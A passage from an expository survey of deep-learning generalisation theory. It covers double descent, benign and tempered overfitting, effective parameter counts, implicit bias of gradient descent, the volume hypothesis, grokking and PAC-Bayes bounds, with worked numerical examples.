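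The measure describes the training procedure and the source together, rather than the hypothesis class. A network has a lower effective complexity on randomly labelled images than on correctly labelled ones if the same training procedure fits fewer of them. The conjecture is informal because it doesn't define "close to *n*" precisely. Finding a network's effective complexity also requires training it on data sets of several sizes, so the measure can't be used to predict how much data a new learner will need.

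If the peak occurs where the model can just fit *n* examples, adding examples moves it towards larger models, so a model that was past the peak may end up at it. In the linear formula with 100 features, σ² = 1 and *r*² = 5, the error rises from 3.5 with 55 examples to 9.5 with 90 and 10 with 110, then falls to 1.0 with 200. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) calls this *sample-wise double descent*. The journal version of *Deep double descent*, by Nakkiran and colleagues, reports that even four times as much data made some deep networks worse.

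This seems to contradict the classical theory, in which more data never hurts, but the classical guarantee is only an upper limit on error, and for 100 features and 90 examples that limit is too weak to rule out anything. The effect also depends on the training method. With the best ridge penalty for each sample size, the four errors in the linear example become 2.9, 2.0, 1.6 and 0.7. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), Nakkiran and colleagues found no model size at which more data hurt once they used early stopping.

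Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, repeated the experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with several levels of label noise and found that the peak was higher when they changed more labels. With the original MNIST labels the peak almost disappeared, and they suspect that mistakes in those labels caused what remained.

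They also trained ten copies of each network from different starting weights and checked whether images that were close together in one copy's hidden layer were also close together in another's. The copies agreed least near the peak and increasingly beyond it. This fits the explanation from linear regression, in which the peak in test error is a peak in variance.

### Benign, tempered and harmful overfitting

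Past the threshold, a model fits the noise in its training labels exactly. *Benign overfitting* means that this does almost no damage, so that with enough data the error still approaches the lowest possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Benign overfitting in linear regression*, worked out when this happens for the minimum-norm solution. The features must vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in very many others. Up to constants, fitting the noise then costs

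σ² (*k*/*n* + *n*/*R*),

where *k* is the number of strong directions and *R* is the effective number of weak ones. The cost vanishes if *k* is much smaller than *n* and *R* is much larger.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 strong features with variance 1 that carry the whole signal, and a million weak features with variance 0.0001 that carry none. The learner can fit the noise in an example's label by putting tiny weights on the weak features. Those weights hardly affect its prediction for a new example, because the weak features of any two examples are almost unrelated.

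With this setup, fitting the noise adds about 0.009σ² to the error. The weak features also absorb some of the signal, which shrinks the ten useful weights by about 9%, much as a ridge penalty would. With *r*² = 5 and σ² = 1, the total error is about 0.05, compared with about 0.01 for the ideal small model, a regression on the ten strong features alone. The exact fit still has an error close to zero, even though it has a thousand times as many weights as examples.

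Overfitting is *tempered* if the error settles at a fixed level above the lowest possible, however much data there is. In the isotropic formula, this happens when the number of features stays at twice the number of examples. The noise then adds σ²/(2 − 1) = σ² to the error at every sample size. Another example is a learner that copies the label of the most similar training example. If 5% of the training labels are wrong, it will be wrong on about 5% of new examples, even with unlimited data. The networks of Zhang and colleagues behaved similarly when some of the training labels were random.

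Overfitting is called *catastrophic* if test error grows without limit or ends up no better than guessing. Linear regression overfits catastrophically when the number of parameters *p* stays close to the number of training examples *n*.

### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, re-examined Belkin and colleagues' experiments without neural networks. They argue that the plots join two different ways of adding parameters, and that test error begins its second fall where one replaces the other.

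Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of leaves in a single decision tree. Once every leaf was pure and the tree could not grow further, they added more trees and averaged their predictions. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. With a fixed number of trees, test error followed a U-shaped or L-shaped curve as the number of leaves grew. With a fixed number of leaves, adding trees only lowered the error. The peak on the combined plot is at the point where Belkin and colleagues stopped growing one tree and started averaging several. By switching earlier, Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it. In the boosting experiment, Belkin and colleagues likewise added boosting rounds until the training error was almost zero, and then averaged several boosted models.

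In linear regression, each new feature gives the model one more weight to fit to the labels until the number of features *p* reaches the number of training examples *n*. Curth and colleagues prove that when *p* > *n*, the minimum-norm solution is the same as an ordinary regression on just *n* new features, each a combination of the original ones. These combinations depend only on the inputs, not the labels. The number of fitted weights therefore stays at *n*, and adding more of the original features only improves the combinations.

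Curth and colleagues separated the two effects by fitting the labels with only the strongest few combinations and then adding features. They again found an ordinary curve for each effect. By switching between the two several times, they produced plots with several peaks, some at more than *n* features, so the peak need not occur at *p* = *n*.

### The effective number of parameters

Curth and colleagues then replaced the parameter count with a measure based on how the models weight the training labels. All of these models predict with a weighted sum of those labels. A single tree, for example, averages the labels in the leaf that a new input reaches. The *effective number of parameters* is *n* times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the inputs of interest. A model that always predicts the average of all the labels has one effective parameter. A model that averages the labels of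 the 5 nearest examples has *n*/5.

A fully grown tree in which every leaf holds one example has *n* effective parameters, because each prediction copies a single label. If ten such trees point to ten different examples, their average has *n*/10. So adding trees raises the parameter count tenfold and lowers the effective number tenfold. (The weights in a tree also depend on the labels, which the learner uses to choose the tests, so for trees the measure leaves out part of their flexibility.)

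The older version of this measure in statistics uses only the training inputs. It can't tell models apart once they fit exactly, because each prediction on a training input is then just that input's own label, and the number is always *n*. Curth and colleagues apply the measure to new inputs as well. For the regression with 100 examples, the formulas give:

| Features | Effective number, training inputs | Effective number, new inputs | Error |
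|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 90 | 900 | 9.0 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,000 | 10.5 |
| 181 | 100 | 124 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 4.6 |

Measured on new inputs, the effective number of parameters rises up to the threshold and falls after it. Curth and colleagues plotted the errors from the experiments of Belkin and colleagues against this number and found that the double descent curves became ordinary U-like curves. They conclude that these experiments are compatible with the traditional view when one measures complexity properly.

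The table supports this only in part. For models past the threshold, error plotted against the effective number does form a U, with its lowest point at 124. But the models with 10 and 1,000 features have the same effective number, 11, and errors of 0.1 and 4.6. The effective number measures variance, meaning how strongly noise in the labels affects predictions, but not bias. It can therefore explain the peak, but it can't fully account for error on its own.

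### How far this reaches for deep networks

The argument about two ways of adding parameters does not apply directly to deep networks. Nakkiran and colleagues changed only the width of their networks and did not switch to averaging or any other method at the threshold. A switch can be hidden in the training procedure, as it is in minimum-norm regression, but nobody can divide a deep network's weights as neatly into those that fit the labels and those that improve the features.

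The effective number of parameters can also be calculated, at least approximately, for neural networks. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) treats training as many small steps, each nearly linear in the weights, and adds them up. This makes the trained network's predictions approximately a weighted sum of the training labels, from which one can calculate the effective number. As networks grew past the interpolation threshold, this number kept rising on training inputs but fell on new ones, along with test error. In training runs where the network began to generalise later, the gap between training and new inputs also opened later.

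*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) reaches a similar result with an effective dimension that counts the directions in weight space that the data determine. It can be computed from the training set alone. Among networks with almost no training error, this count explained nearly all the differences in test error. It is less useful below the threshold, where networks also differ in how well they fit the training data.

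Both results suggest that, past the threshold, a larger network is simpler than a smaller one in the sense that matters for prediction. Wilson makes the same point using description length, arguing that larger models in the second descent fit about equally well but can be more compressible. All of these measure the complexity of the trained network, so they can be applied only after training, and none of them explains why training produces the simpler network.

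The peak in test error also has limited practical importance. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it is not expected to appear with common forms of regularisation such as early stopping. The peak is therefore mainly useful for testing theories, since a theory that predicts a simple U-shaped test error curve for unregularised networks must be wrong.

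### Averaging over many networks

If the peak is due to variance, averaging the predictions of many networks should remove it. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) tests this as part of a more general account. It measures error by *log-loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This is also the length of the shortest code for the label under the model's probabilities, so one can study prediction as a problem of compressing data without knowing its source.

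They compare the trained network with a *Bayes predictor*, which averages the predictions of all possible settings of the weights, giving more influence to those that fit the data better. Their theorem limits the trained network's excess log-loss by the sum of four terms:

- a term for the difference between the true source and the closest one that the class can express,
- the loss that even the best predictor must suffer in the worst case because it doesn't know which source in the class is the true one,
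- the extra loss from starting with a particular *prior*, meaning the weighting of settings before seeing data,
- the gap between the trained network and the Bayes predictor.

The unavoidable loss can only grow as the class grows, as in the classical theory, so it can't explain why test loss falls after the peak. Cheng and Spiegel argue that the peak comes largely from the gap between the trained network and the Bayes predictor.

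They trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, with either 20% or 100% of the labels randomised. To approximate the Bayes predictor, they added random noise during training, which keeps the weights moving among good fits, and averaged the predictions from eight such runs. With 20% random labels, the ordinary networks showed the usual peak near the threshold, but the averaged predictions showed no pronounced peak.

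With 100% random labels, the best possible prediction gives each class a probability of 10%, for a log-loss of 2.303. The model class contains this prediction exactly, so the term for the source is zero. At the width where Cheng and Spiegel report the gap, the average matched this log-loss, while the ordinary networks had a log-loss of 8.659 because they gave high probabilities to wrong labels.

Averaging ordinary networks also reduced the peak in test error. With 20% random labels, averages of 32 or more networks had no peak. With 100% random labels, an average of 16 still had a peak, but a smaller one.

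The experiment supports the claim that the peak depends on returning a single hypothesis rather than an average over many. It doesn't measure the theorem's terms, which involve the worst case over the whole class, so the gap between the theorem's limit and the actual loss could be large. The eight runs also only approximate the Bayes predictor. Longer runs and smaller steps changed the average log-loss by less than 0.02, though individual predictions changed more.

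### A second fall that doesn't help

Large models can also overfit harmfully, as diffusion models show. These models, which generate most AI images, learn to remove noise from images by predicting the random noise added to each training image. Large diffusion models that train for too long start to reproduce their training images, even though predicting noise is a regression problem, where one might expect a larger model to overfit benignly.

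*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) calculates the exact test error of a simplified diffusion model with random features. The training set contains *n* images, and the model sees each one with *c* different samples of noise, where *c* is often in the thousands. The test error starts to rise when the number of features reaches about *n*, however large *c* is. It peaks only at about *n* × *c* features, when the model can fit every noisy copy. After the peak the error falls again, but it levels off above its first minimum.

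The noisy copies of each of the *n* images form a tight cluster around it, like ten near-identical photographs of one scene, so they are not independent examples. A denoiser that is perfect on these clusters moves every noisy picture towards a training image. Training leads a large model towards this denoiser rather than the one that would work for all images from the source. In their calculation, variance falls after the peak, as in ordinary regression, while bias grows. Training still favours a simple exact fit, as usual, but the simplest exact fit to the clusters memorises the training images.

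With *c* = 1, the problem is an ordinary regression, and overfitting is benign. Overfitting is already visibly harmful at *c* = 2, and the harm grows with *c*. As *c* goes to infinity, the peak in test error disappears, leaving a U-shaped curve with its minimum at a small model.

Urfin and colleagues confirmed the pattern with U-Nets, a common type of network for images, on small greyscale photographs of faces. They trained networks with 29,000 to 240 million weights for two million steps. With 2,048 images and 8 noise samples each, test error should peak near 2,048 × 8 × 1,024 pixels, or about 17 million weights, and it peaked roughly there. With 1,000 noise samples per image, the same calculation puts the peak at about two billion weights. Practical models therefore usually fall before the peak, where a larger model does worse.

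Regularisation also changes how test error varies with model size. With the best ridge penalty for each size, the error in the simplified model fell steadily as the number of features grew. With early stopping, the U-Nets' test loss also fell steadily with size, and the large networks had lower test loss than every small network that trained to the end. A standard score for the quality of generated images still had a peak, which Urfin and colleagues attribute to stopping at the lowest test loss and not at the best images. They also cite earlier results showing that a diffusion model learns to produce good new images after a time that does not depend on *n*, while the time it takes to start memorising grows in proportion to *n*. More training images therefore leave a longer period in which it is safe to stop.

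## Why training tends to find simple functions

Past the interpolation threshold, larger networks are often simpler than smaller ones by the measures that track how well they predict, but those measures don't explain how training arrives at the simpler network. For a given architecture and training set, the answer depends on how well a typical setting of the weights predicts, among all the settings that fit every training example. If a typical setting predicts well, the architecture is responsible, because almost any way of finding a fit would work. Otherwise, the training procedure must be selecting unusually good settings. Researchers have proved results supporting both answers, and have compared them by randomly sampling networks that fit the training data.

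### The exact fit that gradient descent reaches

The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes a widespread belief that gradient-based training tends to find solutions that generalise well, even without explicit regularisation. This tendency is called *implicit bias*, and linear regression shows how it can arise.

Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and label 5. Any weights with *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5 fit the example exactly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). Gradient descent on half the squared error starts at (0, 0) and proceeds as follows.

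1. The prediction is 0, which is 5 too low. The gradient is the error multiplied by the inputs, so a step of size 0.1 adds 0.1 × 5 × (1, 2) = (0.5, 1) to the weights.
2. The prediction is now 2.5. The error has halved, so the next step adds (0.25, 0.5).
3. The error keeps halving, and the weights approach (1, 2).

With more examples, each step still adds only multiples of the training inputs, so the weights remain a combination of those inputs. Any other exact fit differs from the learned weights by some vector *v* that changes no training prediction, so *v* is perpendicular to every training input and therefore to the learned weights. By Pythagoras's theorem, the other fit's squared length is the learned weights' squared length plus that of *v*. Gradient descent has therefore found the shortest exact fit, called the minimum-norm solution. In the example, (5, 0) is (1, 2) plus (4, −2), and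 the squared lengths are 25 = 5 + 20.

The argument depends on where training starts. If training starts at (4, −2), it ends at (5, 0), because no step changes the part of the weights perpendicular to the inputs. Whether the minimum-norm solution predicts well is a separate question and depends on the data, as the error formulas for linear regression showed.

### Margins that keep widening

Classifiers usually train on the *logistic loss*, log(1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* is the model's output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. This loss falls as *s* rises but never reaches zero. If a linear classifier gets every training example right, doubling its weights lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that there is therefore no final set of weights to study, only the direction in which they grow. This direction determines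 the boundary between the classes.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction approaches the *maximum-margin* separator, the boundary whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible. This happens because an example's influence on the next step is roughly e^(−*s*). If the weights have length 10 and two examples lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary, the closer one has about 22,000 times as much influence. Training therefore adjusts the weights almost entirely in response to the closest examples, moving the boundary away from them. Unlike in regression, the starting weights don't affect the final direction, because the weights grow until their starting values are negligible.

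Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), the remaining difference shrinks like 1/log *t* after *t* steps. Halving it therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, and halving it again takes a trillion. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training can keep improving a classifier long after its training error has reached zero.

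For deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions, gradient descent finds the same boundary. *Position* (2026), a paper about how to do machine learning research, recounts how Lyu and Li extended the analysis in 2020 to homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without biases. In these networks, multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Once such a network has fitted the data, its margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, keeps growing, which Lyu and Li observed on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their theorem is weaker than the linear one because the weight direction it identifies satisfies the local conditions for a maximum but need not give the widest margin.

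### What the step size rules out

The step size also limits where training can end. In the regression example, the curvature of the loss is 1² + 2² = 5, and a step size above 2/5 makes each step overshoot by more than the last. In general, gradient descent with step size η can't settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η. When networks train with large steps, the curvature typically rises to about this limit and stays near it, which researchers call the *edge of stability*.

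Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) show in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* how stability limits the weights of ReLU networks with one hidden layer and squared error. Each hidden unit contributes the length of its incoming weight vector times the size of its outgoing weight, times a factor that depends on the data. With learning rate η, the sum of these contributions can't exceed 1/η − ½ plus a term that vanishes with the training loss. For η = 0.4 and a perfect fit, the limit is 2. The factor is roughly proportional to the square of the share of training examples on the emptier side of the unit's boundary. All else equal, the product of incoming and outgoing weights can therefore be 2,500 times as large for a unit that separates off 1% of the examples as for one that splits them in half. Stability restricts units that respond to patterns shared by many examples much more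 than units that respond to only a few.

How much this helps depends on whether a unit can isolate a few examples. If all the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, a flat cut can separate any one of them from the rest. Liang and colleagues prove that a network with at most one hidden unit per example can then fit any labels at a point of low curvature. For 1,000 examples with labels between −1 and 1, the curvature is at most 1.003, so even a step size of 1.99 doesn't rule out memorisation. If the inputs instead fill a few *k*-dimensional balls inside a space with many more dimensions, the generalisation gap of every stable solution shrinks at least as fast as *m*^(−1/(2*k* + 4)), where *m* is the number of examples. This rate doesn't depend on the number of input variables, but it is slow. Even for inputs on lines (*k* = 1), halving the bound takes 64 times as much data.

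They tested the contrast with 50 input variables and labels with noise of variance 1. On a sphere, the trained network fitted the noise, and its error against the noise-free labels was 1.02. On a union of 20 lines, the error was 0.07. Most units in the network trained on the sphere responded to less than 10% of the examples, while many units in the network trained on the lines responded to 10–40%. In another test, a network quickly fitted 30,000 random Gaussian inputs exactly but resisted overfitting MNIST images for tens of thousands of steps. This agrees with the finding of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues that networks fit noise images faster than photographs. The theorems don't cover deeper networks or show how the restriction would carry over from layer to layer.

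### Simple functions occupy more of the weight space

The other explanation is that simple functions are more likely even before training. If we draw a network's weights at random, some functions come up far more often than others because more settings of the weights produce them. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) found that the probability of drawing a function falls roughly exponentially as its complexity increases. They measured complexity by how short a standard compression method can make the list of the function's outputs.

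Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether this preference makes networks generalise. They used functions of seven yes/no features and networks with ten layers of 40 units. The networks' tanh activation, a smooth S-shaped function, let the researchers weaken the preference for simplicity by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64.

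When the true function was simple, networks with a strong preference for simple functions predicted much better than those with a weak one. Choosing at random among the functions that fit the training data was no better than guessing. Even under the weak preference, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times more likely than the average function. But the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. A preference that halves each function's probability with each extra bit cancels this growth, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With a weaker preference, a random network is more likely to compute a complex function, because there are so many more of them.

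Mingard and colleagues also connected this to the classical counting bound by discarding every learned function above a chosen level of complexity. The error of a learner with no preference rose in proportion to this limit, as the bound suggests. The network with the strong preference kept learning much the same functions even as the class of allowed functions grew enormously, so its error hardly changed once the limit was high enough to admit the true function.

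Widening the distribution of initial weights also changes where training starts, so the experiment alone can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training procedure. However, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the learned functions using random sampling without gradient descent, and the prediction matched the main trends in the trained networks.

### How much data a random fit needs

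Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, turned this preference into a sample size. Their learner, *guess and check*, draws random weights until a setting fits every training example. They assume that some small network, the *teacher*, labels every input correctly. If a random draw reproduces the teacher's function with probability *p*, the learner needs about 1/*p* guesses at most. The guesses don't depend on the data, so the learner is in effect choosing from a class of about 1/*p* hypotheses, and the counting argument applies. The sufficient number of examples is

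(ln(1/*p*) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

Suppose the teacher has 100 inputs and 10 hidden units, the larger network has 1,000 hidden units, and each weight takes one of 16 values, including zero. The larger network computes the teacher's function if ten of its units copy the teacher's and the other 990 have outgoing weights of zero, whatever their incoming weights are. This fixes only 2,000 of the 101,000 weights, so *p* is at least 16^(−2,000). With ε = δ = 0.05, about 111,000 examples are enough. Counting only networks of the teacher's size gives 56,000, and counting every setting of the larger network's weights gives 5.6 million. Doubling the larger network's width adds about 55,000 examples to the 111,000 figure but doubles the 5.6 million figure.

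For deeper networks, the extra data needed grows only in proportion to the width if each unit has an additional weight that can switch it off. The result depends on a small "teacher" network that labels the data correctly. Buzaglo and colleagues estimate that the bound would give ResNet50, a standard image network, an error of 25% on ImageNet only if a network of about 159,000 weights could label the images correctly. Nobody knows whether such a network exists.

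If weights can be any real number, the chance that a random network copies a teacher network exactly is zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solve this by counting weight settings near an exact copy, which give almost the same output. They prove that if a network of width *w* and depth *d* explains the data, a randomly chosen network of width *W* and depth *D* that fits *m* training examples has an error of order *wdWD*/*m*, ignoring logarithms. For *w* = 10, *d* = 5, *W* = 1,000 and *D* = 20, the product *wdWD* is one million. The larger network's VC dimension is of order 400 million, by the formula for ReLU networks.

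Their theorem also covers wrong labels. The proof adds a narrow spike to the small network for each wrong label. The resulting network is somewhat larger, fits every label, and still agrees with the true function nearly everywhere. If a fixed share *q* of the labels is wrong, the upper bound on the error levels off at about *Wq*, where *W* is the width. With a width of 1,000, the bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong. No one can run the learner at a realistic size, because it needs an astronomical number of guesses.

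### Replacing gradient descent with guessing

Small experiments can test the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that, among weight settings that fit the training set, those that predict well fill much more of the weight space than those that predict badly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that small differences in width could matter greatly because a region twice as wide along each of *N* weights has 2^*N* times the volume. With a million weights, a region just 1% wider in every direction is about 10^4,321 times larger. The paper also cites measurements in which solutions trained on deliberately mislabelled data occupied much smaller volumes than ordinary ones.

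Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, ran guess and check on LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. The task was to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images after seeing 2 to 32 examples. Larger training sets are impractical because a random labelling of 32 examples matches the correct one only once in 4.3 billion tries. They reported that the guessed networks predicted about as well as networks trained with *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which uses a few examples at each step, when the two had similar training loss, adjusted for the size of their weights. Wider guessed networks did better. They noted that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

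Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in Chiang and colleagues' comparison of SGD with guess and check. Chiang and colleagues drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, a wider range than usual. This makes the network's outputs large, so once it classifies the training images correctly, the loss is tiny and SGD practically stops. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, and 2,000 networks per method, SGD from these starting weights was right on 83.6% of test images and guess and check on 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check's accuracy didn't change, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without biases doesn't change its classifications. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, it improved nearly all of them.

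They then varied the size of three types of network, with up to 32 training examples. Widening the networks improved SGD's results but left those of guess and check about the same, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. SGD also produced larger margins in wider networks. Adding layers made guess and check worse, and made SGD worse or left it unchanged, so they attribute the harm from depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful when there is more data.

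Theoretical results support these findings about width but not depth. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which a learner fills in a table from partial measurements by writing it as a product of matrices. It proves that guess and check gets worse with width but improves with depth, and that gradient descent does not get worse with width in the same way.

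Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached larger training sets by replacing guessing with a method from statistical physics. They gave each weight only two possible values and used a random walk that is biased away from combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. This let them estimate how many weight settings have each combination. The longest run took 645 hours. For their basic network of about 76,000 weights, the table compares the most common test accuracy among settings that fit every training example with the accuracy of gradient descent. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small images of clothing, and both tasks have ten classes.

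| Training examples | MNIST, typical fit | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, typical fit | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

In most of Pakman and colleagues' comparisons, gradient descent's advantage shrank with more data. They conclude that the training procedure matters most when examples are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data increase. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with a 2026 study by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, who used larger training sets and often found typical fits as good as those from well-tuned SGD.

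The conclusion is less clear when comparing errors instead of accuracies. On MNIST, the typical fit made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So architecture accounts for much of the improvement over chance, but on MNIST the contribution of training shows no sign yet of disappearing. The experiments also used networks with two-valued weights and at most 600 examples, which is far from ordinary practice.

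### Grokking and the critical amount of data

A network sometimes learns a solution that fits only its training examples, then much later replaces it with one that generalises. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic operations, such as division modulo 97. With half of the table for training, a network fitted nearly all its examples within 1,000 steps but took about a million steps to do equally well on the other half. They called this delayed generalisation *grokking*. Networks took longer to generalise with less data. On one task, when the training set was 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay was especially effective at reducing the data needed to generalise.

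Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe two ways a network can fit its training data. It can memorise each answer or compute the answers by a general method. The network memorises first because that is quicker to learn. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it then favours whichever solution gives equally confident outputs with smaller ones. The memorising solution needs larger weights as examples are added, because it must store each one, while the general solution needs weights of the same size however many examples there are.

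Suppose, for illustration, that memorising needs one unit of squared weight per example and the general solution needs 2,000 units in total. With 1,000 examples, memorising needs less, and the network goes on memorising. With 4,000, the general solution needs less, and the network switches to it after slowly learning it. The *critical dataset size* is the number of examples at which both need the same squared weight, here 2,000. Stronger weight decay multiplies the penalty on both solutions by the same factor, so it can speed up the switch but doesn't change the critical size. Description length behaves similarly, since a lookup table gets longer with every example and a general rule doesn't.

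Varma and colleagues tested the account on addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random labels, which they can only memorise, needed larger weights as the training set grew, while networks that had learned the general method did not. The theory also predicts that grokking can be reversed. When they took a network that had generalised and continued training it on a set smaller than the critical size, its test accuracy collapsed. Changing the strength of weight decay hardly affected the size at which this happened. Near the critical size, some networks improved late but only to a middling accuracy, as expected when neither solution has a clear advantage.

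These tests support the account on the tasks where it was developed, but weight decay can't fully explain grokking. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) produced grokking without any regularisation, in a small network learning a polynomial. They attribute it to a delay before the network starts changing its features instead of only reweighting the ones it started with. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is grokking a computational glass relaxation?*, applied the same kind of sampling as Yang and colleagues to transformers learning arithmetic. They found solutions that generalise despite having large weights, so small weights are not necessary for generalising. The critical dataset size also can't be worked out in advance, since that requires knowing how large the weights of a general solution need to be before anyone has found one.

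### When the simple function is the wrong one

A preference for simplicity helps only if the true function is simple in the same sense. In experiments by Mingard and colleagues, the networks with a strong preference for simplicity lost their advantage as the true function became more complex, and every learner did badly on very complex functions. The preference could also be too strong, so that the function these networks learned most often was typically simpler than the true one.

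A simple cue may also fit the training set by luck. Suppose sellers put stickers on papayas, and whether a papaya has a sticker correctly predicts whether it is tasty 90% of the time. With 20 examples, the chance that this cue fits all of them is 12%. A learner that prefers the simplest exact fit may then learn "tasty if it has a sticker", which has a true error of 10%. With 100 examples, the chance falls to about 0.003%, so more data from the same source solves this problem.

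More data doesn't stop a network from relying on a simple cue if the cue is always right in the source but fails elsewhere. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph in each image. One class had zeros with cars and the other had ones with trucks, so either half was enough to identify the class. Standard networks classified new images of this kind almost perfectly. Shuffling the digits between images reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, while shuffling the photographs barely changed it, so the networks had relied entirely on the digits, the easier half. This still counts as success in classical theory, because its guarantee covers only new examples from the same source.

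Minimum-norm regression shows how arbitrary such a choice can be. Suppose the label and the ripeness input are both +1 for tasty papayas and −1 for others, and the sticker input, +3 with a sticker and −3 without, always has the same sign as ripeness in training. The exact fit with the smallest norm gives ripeness a weight of 0.1 and the sticker a weight of 0.3. For a ripe papaya without a sticker, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model classifies it as not tasty. If the designer had recorded the same sticker information as +⅓ or −⅓, the weights would be 0.9 and 0.3 and the output 0.8, so the model would classify the same papaya as tasty.

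## Error guarantees calculated for trained networks

Sampling experiments suggest that trained networks are simpler than their weight counts imply, but these experiments don't guarantee anything about a particular network. The classical bounds, which depend only on the hypothesis class, are vacuous for large networks. Since 2017, researchers have calculated bounds that depend on the trained network itself, and some of these guarantee a lower error rate than random guessing.

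### The PAC-Bayes bound

The description-length bound already depends on the hypothesis the learner returns. It is wasteful for a neural network because the code has to specify every digit of every weight, including many that make no difference to the predictions. *PAC-Bayes bounds*, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, avoid this waste by covering a whole distribution of similar networks at once.

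Before seeing the data, the designer fixes a probability distribution P over hypotheses, called the *prior*. After seeing the data, the learner chooses another distribution Q, the *posterior*, and draws a fresh hypothesis from Q for each prediction. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state the bound in a form that McAllester proved and Maurer later tightened. With probability at least 1 − δ over the *m* training examples, for every Q at once,

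true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√*m*/δ)) / (2*m*)).

Both errors are averages over draws from Q. KL(Q‖P) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average under Q of ln(Q(*h*)/P(*h*)). It is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on hypotheses that are unlikely under P. If Q always picks the same hypothesis *h*, the divergence equals ln(1/P(*h*)). If P(*h*) is the weight 2^(−*b*) given by a code, this is *b* ln 2, the same as the description-length penalty. The term ln(2√*m*/δ) accounts for the confidence level and is usually tiny compared with the divergence.

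The proof needs no union bound:

1. For one hypothesis fixed in advance, let *g* be the difference between its training error and its true error. Large differences are so rare that the average of e^(2*mg*²) over training sets is at most 2√*m*.
2. P doesn't depend on the data, so the same limit holds after averaging over P. The P-average can therefore exceed 2√*m*/δ on at most a share δ of training sets.
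3. For any quantity *x*, the average of *x* under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^*x* under P. Setting *x* = 2*mg*² and solving for *g* gives the bound. This inequality holds for every Q, so the learner may choose Q after seeing the data.

Suppose P gives a weight a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 around its starting value, and training moves the weight by 1. If the network still works when the weight varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight adds about 2.3 to the divergence, and if the standard deviation can be no more than 0.01, it adds about 4.6. Each further decimal digit of precision adds about 2.3. A weight that can keep its distribution under P adds nothing.

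### A worked case on handwritten digits

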